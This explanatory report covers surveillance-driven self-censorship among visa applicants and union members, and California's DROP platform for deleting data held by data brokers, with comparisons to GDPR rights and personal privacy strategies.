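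The unions, represented by the digital rights group EFF, have the broadest case. EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that surveillance aimed at particular opinions is unconstitutional even if nobody is deported, and says that some union members have already had to make their accounts public. EFF (2026) reported that Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the case to proceed on 1 October 2026. At this stage a court asks whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling doesn't establish that they are true. None of these decisions has blocked the general instruction to make profiles public.

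### Do people censor themselves?

Much of the unions' argument depends on a chilling effect, in which fear deters people from lawful speech. But the US Supreme Court held in 1972 that people can't sue merely because knowing that the army is gathering information on civilians makes them nervous. They must show a real threat of harm.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents many university staff, all surveyed their members. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York sets out the results from the unions' complaint, then attacks them.

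| Union | Already knew of the surveillance | Of these, changed their social media use | Non-citizens who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

People most often restricted posts that criticised the Trump administration or the Israeli government. Some members also stopped attending rallies or turned down union positions, although others reported becoming more involved.

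At least 264 non-citizens said in the surveys that they had changed what they did online, but the surveys can't show how common this is. The UAW has about 120,000 members in higher education, and just over 1,000 members replied. Worried people were probably more likely to reply, although the most frightened may not have wanted to put their fears in writing. The percentages for all members also leave out anyone who hadn't heard of the surveillance. Counting all 1,655 people who replied to the AFT survey would lower the share who changed their behaviour from 33% to 20%.

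The government objects that the surveys don't record what each person stopped posting or what they thought the policy was. It also notes that 254 of the 471 UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens, to whom the screening doesn't apply, and suggests that some had misunderstood it. Some probably had, but 122 AFT members said they were trying to protect international students they knew, which doesn't require misunderstanding the policy. Mistaken fears still silence people, so the mistake matters much less to someone measuring how much speech has disappeared than to a court deciding whether the government is to blame.

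Surveys rely on what people say they did. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney instead looked at what they read, in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures had made the scale of American internet surveillance front-page news. Penney chose 48 articles on subjects such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", using a list of terms that Homeland Security analysts looked for on social media, and examined their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. The method, called interrupted time series, fits an equation of this kind:

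views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 after June 2013, 0 before) + d × (months since June 2013)

Here b is the earlier trend, c is any sudden jump or drop, and d is any change in the trend. Penney found that traffic dropped suddenly, by 20% to 30% depending on the calculation, and that its trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same pattern.

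This design has the advantage of recording real behaviour by people who didn't know they were in a study, but other events in 2013 could also have affected the result. The Boston Marathon bombing that April led people to read about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer even without Snowden. Page views also don't show who stopped reading or why. Reading about car bombs in private is different from criticising a government under one's own name, so the result can't be applied directly to visa applicants.

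Experiments can reduce the role of coincidence by assigning people at random. In a 2016 study by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, 255 people saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, and some first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Those who read the reminder and thought such monitoring was justified were less willing to express opinions they believed were unpopular. In more recent experiments, such as those with the music player and the job applications, people also adjusted their behaviour to whoever or whatever they thought was assessing them. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do, and nobody in any of these experiments risked losing a visa. Real fear might have a much larger effect, but researchers can't ethically create it.

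Silence is hard to measure because a post that someone decides not to write leaves no trace. A student who hasn't mentioned Gaza since March may be afraid, busy or no longer interested. Researchers would normally compare people affected by a policy with similar people who aren't, such as foreign students with American ones, but here the Americans have changed their behaviour too. If all 257 non-citizens in the UAW's results were among the 770 who already knew of the surveillance, about 50% of the citizens had altered their social media use, against 84% of the non-citizens. A study that treated the citizens as unaffected would attribute only the difference of 34 or 35 percentage points to the policy. Researchers would also need a record of which students were foreign and what they used to say about politics, and the people they most needed to include would have good reason to refuse to take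 part.

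## California's single request to delete data held by brokers

Data brokers collect and sell data on people they have no direct dealings with, and being careful about what you post doesn't remove the data they already hold. Since August 2026, brokers registered in California have had to act on deletion requests that residents file once with the state, instead of with each company.

### What brokers sell, and to whom

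Brokers buy data from apps, shops and other brokers, and copy public records such as house sales. The data includes where people go, how often they see friends and family, and inferences about their income, religion and politics, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from the state's privacy regulator, also lists reproductive health, union membership and Social Security numbers.

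Some brokers add to what a company already knows about its customers. SalesIntel, which the regulator fined in August 2026, offers more than 200 million professional contacts, 54 million mobile numbers and inferences about people's career changes (CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026)). If a luggage shop knows only Nadia's name and email address, a broker could supply her phone number, an estimate of her income and the label "childless traveller". The shop could then upload her email address to an advertising platform, such as ChatGPT's, that matches customer lists to its users.

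Other brokers sell ready-made lists of people to advertise to. ROR Partners used data on over 262 million Americans to build consumer profiles and advertising lists, according to Metaverse Law's *CalPrivacy’s Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force*. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* describes a smaller firm, Datamasters, that sold lists of people chosen by sensitive characteristics.

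For a few dollars, anyone can enter a name on a people-search site and get a home address, phone numbers and the names of relatives. The man indicted for politically motivated killings in Minnesota in 2025 allegedly had a list of more than 45 officials' addresses from such sites, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 883 (Lowenthal)* (2026).

### Removing data one company at a time

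Xu and Li's interviews show why people rarely clear up their data themselves. While preparing for her interview, one participant found that apps still had all her previous addresses, including some she had forgotten living at. She called the data her "whole life history" and planned to set aside time to delete some of it, but said there were too many apps to worry about them all. Another was hesitant about ChatGPT at first, but had shared so much that the hesitation had gone. A third wanted companies to delete data automatically after a certain time.

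The researchers chose these 12 people because they were worried about their data, so most people probably do even less. But the participants were dealing with apps they had installed themselves. To get brokers to delete their data, they would first have to find out which brokers had it.

Californians could already ask each broker separately to delete their data, but about a quarter of some 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. People may not have cared, but brokers also made requests hard to submit. Reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that hid the pages from Google searches, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026). At ten minutes each, 650 requests would take more than 100 hours, and people would have to repeat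 them whenever a broker bought their data again.

Paid removal services offer to do this work, but their results are mixed. In 2024 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested seven of them on people-search sites, using 32 volunteers. Within four months, the services had removed 35% of the volunteers' entries. The two best removed 68% and 65%, and opting out by hand removed 70%. Each figure is based on only a few people.

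In a 2025 study by Jiahui He and colleagues, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, participants subscribed to four services. The services removed 48.2% of the records they found, but participants recognised only 41.1% of the records as about themselves. A long list of removals may therefore include many records of strangers with similar names.

### How the state's request works

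The Delete Act, which California passed in 2023, created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). It opened to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describe the process. Suppose Nadia now lives in California:

1. She proves that she is a resident through a separate state system, which tells DROP only whether she has passed.
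2. She enters her name, email addresses and phone numbers. She can add identifiers for her phone, television and car, which some brokers use to track people.
3. DROP immediately hashes these details, meaning that it turns each one into a scrambled code. The same email address always produces the same code, while an address that differs by one letter produces a completely different one.
4. Each broker downloads the codes at least once every 45 days, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
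5. If it finds Nadia, it has 45 days to delete her data, and must tell its contractors to do the same. It must also keep deleting any new data it acquires about her.

If Nadia files on 1 September, a broker could therefore take until 30 November. A law signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026), shortens both periods to 30 days. The change presumably applies from January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect.

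Nadia has to hand over personal data to get her records deleted. Hashing limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because every broker must know how to produce the codes and there are fewer than 10 billion possible American phone numbers. A dishonest broker could hash all of them and learn the numbers of people who had asked for deletion, including people it had never heard of.

DROP still requires less personal information than some brokers did. According to TrustArc, LocateSmarter required people's full name, postal address and the last four digits of their Social Security number before it would stop selling their data. Such strict checks make little sense for opt-out requests, because an impostor who stops the sale of Nadia's data hardly harms her.

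### What happens to one person's data

The table shows how four invented brokers might respond to Nadia's request.

| What the broker holds | Result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Her current email address, labelled "childless traveller" | Deleted | The broker erases the record and may not sell new data about her |
| A phone number she shares with her partner | Opted out | The broker can't tell which of them asked, so it may keep the data but not sell it |
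| An old address, filed under an email account she has forgotten | Not found | The record stays on sale |
| The price of her house, from public records | Exempt | The broker may keep it |

"Not found" is the least informative result, because the broker may have nothing on Nadia or may have a record that doesn't match what she entered. She can improve the chances of a match by adding more identifiers, but this gives the state more data. The request is also less effective against people-search sites because some phone numbers are shared and addresses often come from public records.

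Even if every broker did its job perfectly, much of Nadia's footprint would survive:

- **Data held by companies she uses.** Instagram and OpenAI got her data from her directly, so the request doesn't cover it. She can ask each of them separately. Until 2027, California lets ordinary businesses refuse to delete data they acquired from third parties, a gap that a new law will close (CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026)).
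- **What other people have shared.** Her aunt's comment stays on the platform, and Clara's Muse keeps its page about her.
- **Copies already sold.** The Delete Act makes a broker pass the request to its contractors, but not to the luggage shop that bought her details last year.
- **Whatever AI models have learned.** Developers of generative AI are among the buyers that brokers must disclose, and deleting the broker's copy doesn't change a model already trained on it.

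Some personal data also falls outside the Act because other laws cover it, including much of what credit bureaus and banks hold.

### Is it working?

By early October 2026, more than 550,000 people had signed up, up from 300,000 in June. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) counted just over 580 registered brokers in June, and there were more than 650 by October. The regulator reports that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. It describes these as results from the first three months of processing, although it published them after little more than two.

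A hundred brokers is about 15% of those registered. The rest haven't necessarily kept anything, since many may never have had data on that person or may not have processed the request yet. But brokers report these figures themselves. Nadia can check a people-search site by looking herself up, but she has no way to see inside an advertising broker's database.

The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents to help test whether brokers comply. CalPrivacy also planned to review how brokers handled requests in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026). Brokers won't need independent audits until 2028.

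A broker owes a penalty of $200 a day for failing to register, and the same for each deletion request it wrongly fails to carry out. Ignoring 10,000 valid requests would cost $2 million a day. The industry has asked for limited enforcement during the first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

So far, the fines have been much smaller and mainly for failing to register. ROR Partners paid $56,600, Datamasters paid $45,000, and LocateSmarter paid $110,490, partly for its intrusive form. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* counts LocateSmarter's as the thirteenth registration case. A broker that isn't registered doesn't receive Nadia's request. The fines are probably too small to worry a large broker, but a company that registers late also has to start processing deletions.

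### The rights of access and erasure in Europe

The GDPR gives people broader rights but no single place to use them. The right of access would let Nadia ask any organisation what data it holds on her, where the data came from and who has received it. The right of erasure would let her ask an organisation to delete her data, for example because it no longer needs the data or she has withdrawn her consent. Organisations normally have a month to respond. They can refuse for reasons such as a legal duty to keep the data or the protection of free expression.

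These rights cover Instagram and a luggage shop as well as brokers. An organisation that erases data must also tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so a European request can reach copies that California's can't. But Nadia would have to find and write to each broker herself, so she might remove less data overall even if each company's deletion were more thorough.

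DROP also doesn't show people what they are deleting. Californians can separately ask a broker for a copy of their data. If Nadia wants to know what a broker has inferred about her, she should request that copy before she files for deletion.

Access requests need stricter identity checks than deletion requests because they can expose data to an impostor. In 2019 the researcher James Pavur, with his fiancée's permission, sent access requests in her name to more than 150 organisations. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% sent it to him without properly checking who he was.

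### Deleting, withholding, separating or falsifying

Withholding information is more reliable than deleting it, because nobody can sell data they never had. It works best for details people volunteer, such as their employer's name on a profile, and poorly for details they must provide to get a service, such as a delivery address, or that others reveal about them. People who withhold information can also lose friends, advice or a say in public debate.

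People can also separate their identities. Several of Xu and Li's participants used nicknames and profile pictures that didn't show their faces. One gave a dating app only part of her name, but feared that a match could search for it and find her on Strava, a fitness app that displayed her real name. If Nadia used a separate email address for each shop, brokers would find it harder to link her purchases, but she would have to enter every address in DROP for it to find all her data.

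False details have a similar drawback. A false name or phone number may mislead a broker, but if Nadia's deletion request contains the real one, the broker may not find the record and will go on selling it. A mistaken profile can also harm her if an employer or lender relies on it. Posting pictures at misleading times, as two participants did to hide their current location, protects against a stalker without making anyone's records inaccurate.

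For most people, the best approach is probably to withhold the few details that could do serious harm, use separate addresses where that is easy, and file the state's deletion request for the rest. The request takes less than ten minutes and continues to apply, while the other strategies need constant attention.

All four require people to act, and about 1.4% of Californians have signed up for DROP. In 2026 the state legislature passed a bill that would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal data, with a narrow exception for credit agencies (Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026)). It would have protected people who had never heard of data brokers. The governor vetoed it, calling a categorical ban "a step too far" (Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).
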